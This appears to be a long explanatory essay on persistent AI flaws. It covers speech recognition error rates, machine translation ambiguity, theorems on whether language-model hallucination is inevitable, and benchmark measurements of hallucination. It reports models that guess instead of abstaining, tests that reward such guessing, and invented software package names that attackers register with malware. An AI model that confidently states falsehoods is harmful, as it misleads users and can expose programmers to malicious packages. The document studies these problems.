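Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate that August, in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), matching IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard. But human error rates depend on how much effort people make, and *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) discusses where to set the human benchmark. Conversation is also ambiguous, and even careful transcribers disagree about 4% of the words. When a system gets near that level, some of its remaining "errors" may be words on which people also disagree.

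The parity claims were weak evidence of how well systems handled ordinary recordings. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial systems on real conversations and found error rates much higher than the published records.

### Speech errors in 2025 and 2026

The best current systems on the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public ranking of speech recognisers, have an error rate of about 4.4%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). The top system has an error rate of about 2% on speech read aloud and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. These figures cover many kinds of recording, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the Switchboard table.

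Harrington and her co-authors tested a freely available speech recogniser, CrisperWhisper, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional British accents. Each recording was clear and had only one speaker, but about 10% of the transcript was wrong. The system got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It transcribed "Gurmukhi", the name of a script, as "good monkey". Fortner had described this kind of mistake, in which a common phrase replaces a rare word that carries the meaning. The flaw persists, but it did not hold accuracy at 80% as he expected.

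Error rates for individual speakers can differ widely from the average. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) found error rates from 3% for one man to 32% for another in the same recordings. The second man spoke fast and indistinctly and often broke off in the middle of a word. Wormald and Harrington wrote that his speech marked the limits of what the system could reasonably do.

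Even so, that isn't the task's ceiling, because the researchers managed to transcribe him themselves after several rounds of listening. They couldn't make out 69 passages across all the recordings, though the recogniser produced words for 57 of them. All 69 come closer to a true limit, since nobody could tell whether a machine's version was right.

Speech recognition is less accurate on accents that are scarcer in training data. On African-accented English, *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers, but above 25% in many systems for West and North African speakers. Most models had error rates above 40% on a set of recordings full of African names. Error rates are also higher on technical terms. In *S³-Bench* (2026), the strongest models had overall error rates of 8% to 10% on spoken scientific questions, but the best offline model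 missed over 36% of the specialist terms.

A system can do badly on names and still score well overall because names are rare. They made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in the dictation test in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). The system with the largest gap wrote names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its total error rate. Much of the gap came from messages that people whispered or recorded next to a running fan. In recordings made in quiet conditions, no system was clearly worse at names than at other words. For ordinary names, the flaw seems to depend on how much of the speech is audible and is unlikely to be built into the method.

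### Translation and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, claimed to prove that it was impossible. He published the proof in 1960, fifty years before Fortner, as an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. His example was a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

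A translator has to know that this pen is a child's playpen, since most languages use different words for a playpen and a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued as follows:

1. Neither the grammar nor the surrounding sentences settle which pen the writer meant.
2. Readers choose the playpen because they know how big pens, playpens and toy boxes are.
3. A machine would therefore need general knowledge of the world, in effect a universal encyclopedia.
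4. The number of facts that people know is in some sense infinite, so nobody could supply them, and the idea was "utterly chimerical".

He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could find the right meaning. His argument concerned translation that was both fully automatic and high quality. He thought machines could still be useful if people corrected their output or accepted rougher translations.

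Six years later, a committee advising the US government was more pessimistic about the usefulness of machine translation. In *Language and Machines*, better known as the ALPAC report after the committee's initials, it judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. It recommended supporting basic language research and tools to help human translators. American funding for machine translation then shrank for many years.

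ALPAC described the programs of 1966 fairly and did not claim to have found a permanent limit. Its prediction first proved wrong on narrow tasks. By the late 1970s, a Canadian program was translating public weather forecasts, which use few words and repeat the same phrases. The committee had also assumed that researchers would have to understand language much better before translation could improve, but the later advances came largely from programs that learned from millions of sentences people had already translated.

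Bar-Hillel's first three steps have held up well. The fourth failed because he assumed that people would have to write the knowledge as separate facts. A language model learns much of this knowledge by predicting text, since what people write about toy boxes and playpens reflects how big those things are. It can choose the more likely of two meanings without knowing every fact in the encyclopedia.

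His own sentence is now too famous to be a fair test, because models have probably read it along with the explanation. In 2022 Campolungo and colleagues built DiBiMT, a set of new sentences containing ambiguous words, and found that translation systems tended to choose the most common meaning. A year later Iyer, Chen and Birch reported that language models, given suitable examples or extra training, could match or beat leading translation systems on such sentences in four of five language directions. The flaw had shrunk, but rare meanings were still harder to translate than common ones, just as rare names are still harder to recognise in speech.

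Translation also had a dispute over parity with humans. In 2018 Microsoft reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then had professionals compare human and machine translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. The preference for human translations was stronger with whole documents, where a sentence that looks fine by itself can clash with the one before.

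The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now has people judge systems on several kinds of text. In its 2024 evaluation, a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came first in most language pairs. The organisers still subtitled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". For 2025 they picked harder texts because the old ones no longer separated the best systems well, so scores from different years don't directly show how fast translation is improving.

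### What a forecaster could have known in 2010

A careful reader in 2010 could have found most of the faults in Fortner's evidence. The NIST results were public, and his critics pointed out within days that he had omitted some. It was also clear that people understood telephone calls far better than machines did. That ruled out 80% as the task's ceiling, though it didn't show how a machine could do better.

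The forecaster could also have found good reasons to doubt the method. New Savanna (2010) recounts a seminar a couple of years earlier at which an IBM researcher said the technology was about to level off below human performance. The researcher seems to have been right about the systems he knew.

The replacement was also visible, but only to specialists. Researchers had combined neural networks with speech recognisers years before, without displacing the standard method. At a workshop in December 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented promising results from using deep networks for the small task of identifying individual speech sounds. Someone who knew of this work could have thought the new method had a fair chance of succeeding, but could hardly have predicted when.

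A forecaster without such knowledge might have used Lindy's law to judge the plateau by its age alone. By that method, a plateau that began in 2001 would have had an 18% chance of ending within two years and a 53% chance of ending within ten, which would have been a better forecast than Fortner's.

### Does needing a new method mean a long wait?

Scott Alexander applied the same rule to AI as a whole in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He granted, for the sake of argument, that language models can't become AGI and that a new paradigm is needed, but he argued against those who conclude that AGI is therefore far off.

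He dates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen years ago. Under Lindy's law, the median wait is therefore nine years for another advance as large as the transformer and sixteen years for one as large as deep learning. The law also implies a one-in-four chance of the first within three years and of the second within about five.

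Alexander thinks these estimates are, if anything, too cautious. Easy discoveries may run out, but the number of researchers is growing fast, and AI can increasingly help them. He also expects a new method to spread quickly because the companies already have the computers to run it. If language models stop improving, he predicts that laboratories will spend a few confused months trying the ideas they already have, and that progress will then resume where it left off.

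Speech recognition partly supports him. From 1995 to 2004, the error rate fell by about 11% a year. At that rate, it would have reached 5.1% around 2014. It reached that level in 2017, so the plateau delayed progress by about three years, although the tests weren't all the same. But that delay was longer than a few months, and the field needed about six years to get from the first large gains with deep networks to parity on Switchboard.

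New methods can't be scheduled, however, and the rule can be badly wrong even for the landmarks on Alexander's own list. The last one before deep learning is the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967. In 2009 the rule would have given a 2% chance of another such advance within a year, and a 25% chance within 14 years. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010. In 1968 the same rule would have predicted an advance by about 1969, but the next one came four decades later.

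AGI might also need a particular advance that the next new method does not provide. Alexander's 25% is the chance of any advance as large as the transformer. If such an advance had an even chance of being the one needed, the 25% would fall to about 12%. In translation, two new methods left an old problem unsolved. Programs that learned from translated text arrived around 1990 and neural translation in the 2010s, and both improved the results a great deal. Yet in 2022, more than sixty years after Bar-Hillel's box example, neural systems tested on DiBiMT still chose the wrong meaning of some words.

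## Proofs that language models must make things up

Several research groups have tried to prove that no amount of effort will stop language models from hallucinating. Such a proof could show that the flaw is built in, which its persistence alone can't show. Other groups have proved that hallucination is avoidable, or that it can become as rare as anyone likes. These theorems are compatible because the researchers define hallucination differently and make different assumptions about which questions a model has to answer.

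### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a function that turns each input text into an output text. It assumes that every input has exactly one correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in a numbered list, and do the same with the questions. Then choose the correct answer to question 1 so that it differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 so that it differs from model 2's, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the truth reverses the answers in bold:

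| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model in the list gets at least one question wrong, even if the list is endless. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result by making the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

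The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which according to the paper covers all existing language models. No program can list every computable function that always gives an output, so for computable models in general, the proof defines a separate set of correct answers for each model.

The proof doesn't depend on a model's design, size or training data. It also applies to any other program that answers questions, and such programs have been useful for decades. The proof defines the correct answers only so that they contradict the listed models, and there is no reason to think that facts in history or chemistry work like that. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, so the result applies there too. At most, this shows that each model gets some question wrong, but not how often anyone would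 ask that question.

Their definition also counts some honest answers as hallucinations. One of their examples of an impossible task is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 10^15 strings, far more than any chatbot could write out. A chatbot that truthfully replied that the list was too long would still be hallucinating by this definition, because its reply isn't the list.

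Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets outside information from a search engine, database or calculator. They also acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors on problems within a model's computing ability. Such errors include invented book titles and many of the other hallucinations people complain about.

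### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They construct a single set of correct answers on which every possible model makes infinitely many errors, though no program can compute such a set. They then show that these errors can be too rare to matter.

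An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose users choose from an endless list of questions, and half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users ask one of those only once in about a million queries. If it learns the next ten answers, it fails only once in about a billion queries.

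Their theorem holds for any set of correct answers and any fixed distribution of queries. Given enough good data, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. The proof uses a deliberately crude program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so enough data will cover nearly everything that users ask.

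The theorem assumes that all the training answers are acceptable and that future questions follow the same pattern as the training questions. It may also need a very large amount of data. For questions of up to 20 characters, written in an alphabet of 27 characters, the formula requires more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't think real models need that much. They assumed nothing about the structure of language, so their program can't learn from patterns as a real model does.

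Neither theorem predicts how often a chatbot will be wrong. Suzuki and colleagues are right that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice. Those must come from the data or the algorithm, and developers can change both.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a more informative result, a minimum error rate, but only for arbitrary facts. These are facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that false claims far outnumber true ones, and that nothing distinguishes true claims from false ones among claims absent from the training text.

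They also assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Claims that a calibrated language model generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know", and illustrated it with birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The minimum error rate then follows in four steps:

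1. Take out one statement at random and look for the same birthday in the rest of the text. In 20% of cases it won't be there. So about 20% of new statements from the same source will also give a birthday that the model has never seen.
2. A calibrated model imitates its source, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will belong to such people.
3. It has no basis for choosing a date, so it is right about once in 365 times.
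4. It is therefore wrong in about 20% × 364/365 of its statements, or 19.95%.

The exact theorem subtracts corrections for chance. With 100 million statements and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0%, with 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about 20.1%, so the guaranteed minimum couldn't be much higher. The 2024 version had a much larger correction, 82 percentage points for birthdays, so it would have guaranteed nothing in this example.

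More text may not help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't cover the titles of published books and articles, because most of them appear in several places. Invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations, yet Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why models had to produce them. They also found no statistical reason why models had to make mistakes when summarising a document, since a system could check the summary against the original. They wrote that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

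A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Suppose it gives the birthdays it has seen and answers "I don't know" for the other 20%. It is never wrong, but its output no longer matches its training data, in which every statement gives a date. Under the theorem, this mismatch is a miscalibration of 20 percentage points, which reduces the guaranteed error rate to zero. A model can therefore be badly calibrated in this technical sense and still correctly report what it does and doesn't know.

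### Generating and checking

Kalai and colleagues also extended the argument from birthdays to errors of every kind, by comparing generation with an easier task. A classifier sees a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and has to say which are which. Any language model can do this job. If E is the number of possible errors, it labels a text valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/E. The theorem then says:

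generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid texts, which is usually far smaller than E, and δ measures miscalibration.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. If it rejects a valid text, the model gives that text too little probability. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other low-probability texts, and most of it goes to errors because few of those texts are valid. The factor of two appears again because valid texts make up only half of the test.

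For birthdays, this gives the same answer as before. The classifier rejects every date for the people it has never seen, so it wrongly rejects 20% of the valid half of the test. Its error rate on the whole test is therefore 10%, and doubling that gives 20%.

The theorem also applies when a pattern exists but the model can't represent it. Trigram models, the leading language models of the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so on this pair it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. This ceiling was mathematically proven, but it applied to one method, and models that use the whole sentence don't have it.

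In a more recent case, the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered in ten trials that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one.

### Why tests reward guessing

The birthday theorem applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers then train them further to be helpful and truthful, and at that stage a model could learn to decline to answer or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues say finished chatbots still guess because of how they are tested. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, scores better on average than not answering.

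"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident then has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

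| Confidence | No penalty | Threshold 50% (costs 1) | Threshold 75% (costs 3) | Threshold 90% (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer false statements, but they also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

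The scoring rule helps only if a model can judge how likely its answers are to be right. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will keep answering, and with the 75% threshold it will lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The mathematics also doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from public tests. Developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training, whatever the tests reward.

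### What OpenAI said about inevitability

Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI. Two weeks after it came out, Computerworld ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". In a university library's blog post, *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, McKissock (2025) cited that article and told readers that hallucinations are inevitable, even if they become less frequent.

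OpenAI had said the opposite. Its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published with the paper, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." The paper has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". As a counterexample, it describes a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

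The headline probably came from confusing accuracy with how often a model says something false. OpenAI did say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered. But a model that declines to answer those questions loses accuracy without saying anything false.

However, OpenAI's counterexample shows only that a system can avoid hallucination. Few people would want that system as a chatbot, because a useful model also has to answer most of what people ask.

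### What abstaining costs

In the birthday example, a model that always answers is right about 80% of the time and wrong about 20% of the time. An ideal model that abstains when it doesn't know is also right about 80% of the time, but it is never wrong. No model can do much better than 80% from that text, because the text doesn't contain the other birthdays. So the theorem implies a ceiling on how many questions a model can answer correctly from a given text, but not a minimum number of false statements. Access to a register of births would raise the ceiling, just as looking things up raises the one that Majumdar derived.

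*Innovation* (2026) proves a bound on hallucination for claims that were not in a model's training text. If true claims are rare among these and nothing distinguishes them from false ones, any model hallucinates at a rate proportional to how often it makes such claims. More training text weakens one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, but not this one. The bound also assumes that new claims follow no pattern, so it doesn't cover addition, for example, where a model that has learned the method can be right about sums it has never seen.

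A model that avoids false answers may have to abstain even on questions that have definite answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses established results about what computers can't do to examine the trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions. Suppose a model is asked whether a computer program will eventually print 0 or 1. It could run the program and wait, but some programs never print anything, so at some point it has to give up. If the model always either answers or abstains, and is never wrong, it must abstain on infinitely many programs that would have printed an answer. As with the diagonal argument, this doesn't show that people would often ask about such programs.

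A more practical difficulty is that a model needs memory to identify the limits of its knowledge. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that must distinguish random facts from plausible falsehoods but has too little memory to store every fact exactly. They prove that, even with perfect data and training, the most efficient strategy gives high confidence to some falsehoods instead of abstaining or forgetting.

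Guo and Li compare this with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set but sometimes accepts an item that doesn't. By a classical result, a filter that recognises every member and wrongly accepts a share ε of other items needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per member. Cutting ε tenfold therefore takes about 3.3 more bits per fact. A given amount of memory sets a minimum error rate, but that minimum falls quickly as memory is added. A designer who preferred gaps in the model's knowledge to falsehoods could presumably also store fewer facts with more memory for each, or have the model check a database.

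### Errors in an open world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that abstention can't solve the whole problem because an intelligent system has to go beyond what it has memorised. If somebody tells it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it shouldn't say "I don't know" when asked to double 1. But its generalisations can be wrong. Xu uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that gets food at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered.

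He separates false memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, where it draws a wrong conclusion about something new. He writes that developers can in principle correct the first kind of error, but that the second is inevitable because the future may not resemble the past. A second model that checks the first wouldn't remove the problem, since the checker also has to generalise.

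This is a good argument that errors will never reach zero, but it doesn't show how common they will be. It also applies to people, as Bowen Xu accepts, so it can't show that machines will never become as reliable as people.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies hallucination rates in a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings that count as correct. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals a new string from it at each step. The generator must respond each time with a correct string that the opponent hasn't revealed.

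If the languages in the collection can be put in a numbered list, the generator has a strategy that makes only finitely many errors. All the languages that computer programs can define form such a collection. Panigrahi and colleagues found that larger collections span every degree of difficulty. For some, errors never stop but their long-run rate is zero. If errors came only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, for example, the generator would have made 1,000 errors after a million steps, a rate of 0.1%, and a million errors after a trillion steps, a rate of 0.0001%. For any rate above zero, there is also a collection for which that rate is the lowest the generator can achieve, and for one collection the opponent can prevent the generator from ever producing a correct string.

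A generator could avoid errors by producing only a narrow range of strings. But for collections that fit in a numbered list, it can cover half of the language and still eventually stop making errors. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. The theorem sets no limit on how many steps the generator needs before its errors stop.

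## How often language models make things up

The theorems on hallucination do not predict how often a chatbot will say something false, so researchers have to measure it. Over the past year, the best models have given far fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions. But a widely reported figure called the hallucination rate has risen for some models and fallen for others, because it measures something narrower than how often a model hallucinates.

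### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis, the firm that ranks video generators, also runs the best documented of these counts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The model being tested cannot use a search engine or documents, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

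The marks give three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the percentage of all questions that the model gets right.
- The *net score* is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

On the December 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 comes first with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Its hallucination rate follows from those two figures:

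1. It answers 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly.
2. It fails to get 100 − 79 = 21% of them right.
3. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time, and otherwise it declines or gets the answer partly right. The 57% is not the share of all its answers that are false.

Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, because they decline to answer much more often than other models. They got at most about 66% of the questions right, because with so few wrong answers, a higher accuracy would have put them in the top three net scores. A model with 66% accuracy would be wrong on only 1.4% of all questions, but would leave about a third unanswered or partly answered.

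Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the hypothetical Gemini about 65. If it loses three, as in the 75%-threshold version of the scoring rule, Fable 5.2 drops to 43 and the hypothetical Gemini only to 62.

A model that knows little can easily get a low hallucination rate by answering few questions. Even by net score, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested.

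### Results since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* test in 2025, it reported that all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leading scores have risen quickly since then.

| Ranking | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 5 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| March 2026 | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
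| September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026, new questions | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000 that leaves out those the models had mastered. Most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the improvement by an unknown amount. Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed its grading models in August, which slightly raised scores on the affected tests.

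Comparisons between models are safer within one ranking. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* for March 2026 lists each model's accuracy and hallucination rate, from which readers can calculate its share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 69% |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% |
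| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, with reasoning | 17% | 22% | 61% | 26% |

Wrong answers fell by a quarter from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, while the hallucination rate rose slightly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported at the time that the rate had not improved. That was correct about the model's willingness to guess, but a user asking these questions would still have received fewer false answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro are wrong equally often, yet Haiku's hallucination rate is about half as high. This is because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model fails to get right, and Haiku has many more of those.

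A steady hallucination rate is therefore poor evidence of a plateau. As a model learns more, it gets the easier questions right and they drop out of the denominator, leaving only the ones it still can't answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% in November 2025, and Fable 5.2 had a higher rate of 57% a year later. Yet Fable 5.2 got only 12% of its questions wrong, on a harder set, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

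### Models that began to guess more

Hallucination has also risen, most famously in OpenAI's o3. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, its in-house test about public figures, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Both are reasoning models, so the result suggested that better reasoning might come with more hallucination. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false.

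The March ranking supports this. o3 attempted about 12 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, and got roughly 4 of them right and 8 wrong. If o3 had declined those questions, it would have looked no worse than o1.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern when it ran without reasoning. Between versions 4 and 4.6, its right answers rose from 22% to 38%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 32% to 41%. Gemini's wrong answers more than halved between 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so whether hallucination appears to be getting worse or better depends on which model family one follows.

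Changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort setting from medium to maximum raised its share of right answers by about six points and its share of wrong answers by about seven.

When the test launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because of their accuracy. By December 2026, Google had the lowest rates, though its Gemini 3 Pro had been among the models most prone to guessing a year earlier. Developers evidently determine how readily a model answers, whether deliberately or as a side effect of training, and can change it within months.

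### Invented software packages

The best evidence that hallucination persists comes from programming. Code written by a language model often tells the computer to download a package, a ready-made piece of software with a unique name. If the model makes up a name that no package has, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for somebody to install it.

Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models from the 2024 era invented 5.2% of the software packages they named, while open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live Python and JavaScript registries.

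| Model | Reasoning setting | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no extended thinking | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no extended thinking | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | default | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | default | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | minimal | 5.0% |

These results don't establish that two years passed without progress, because GPT-4 Turbo was a flagship, while two of the five newer models are small, cheap ones and three of the five ran with little or no reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do with more reasoning. Open models have clearly improved, since DeepSeek V3.2 now does as well as its commercial rivals. However, the newer models did no better even though they may have trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025.

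Measurement errors inflated the rates in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%. The rates fell by about a fifth in November 2026, after Churilov replaced an outdated list of packages and stopped counting some correct code as invented. That code had been miscounted because the name a Python program uses for a package can differ from the name used to install it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. More than half of these differ from a real package's name by one character, and Churilov suggests that the models learned informal names from the same tutorials or applied a naming convention too broadly. Because the models share these errors, comparing their answers would not catch them, and extra training by one company would not protect users of another company's models.

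Programmers could catch invented package names by looking them up in the registries, which list every package that exists. The models Churilov tested answered from memory, and Churilov notes that models which can look things up might avoid the problem entirely. Until programmers check names routinely, the invented ones are a real danger. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

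### When the model can look things up

Language models with web search can now answer nearly every question on some tests of short facts. GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the answer key may itself be wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a harder test. It has 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two questions from another model. Outside programming, the model being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then opened the sources to check whether they existed and supported the claims.

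The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still failed on 30% of this test. The figures for research questions show where search helped.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, all subjects | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, all subjects | 54% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, research: bad reference | 39% | 7% |
| Opus 4.5, research: source doesn't support claim | 84% | 30% |
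| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: bad reference | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, research: source doesn't support claim | 74% | 52% |

Search removed most of the bad references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. One cause is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

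These percentages count a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. Fan and colleagues checked the judge against human readers on only about 120 claims, and its decisions about content differed from theirs about 12% of the time. The models date from late 2025, so the results show that search alone did not eliminate hallucinations then. Within each family, larger or newer models did consistently better.

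### News answers and court filings

Ordinary users ask easier questions than these tests do, but they rarely tell the chatbot not to answer when unsure. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was poor in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

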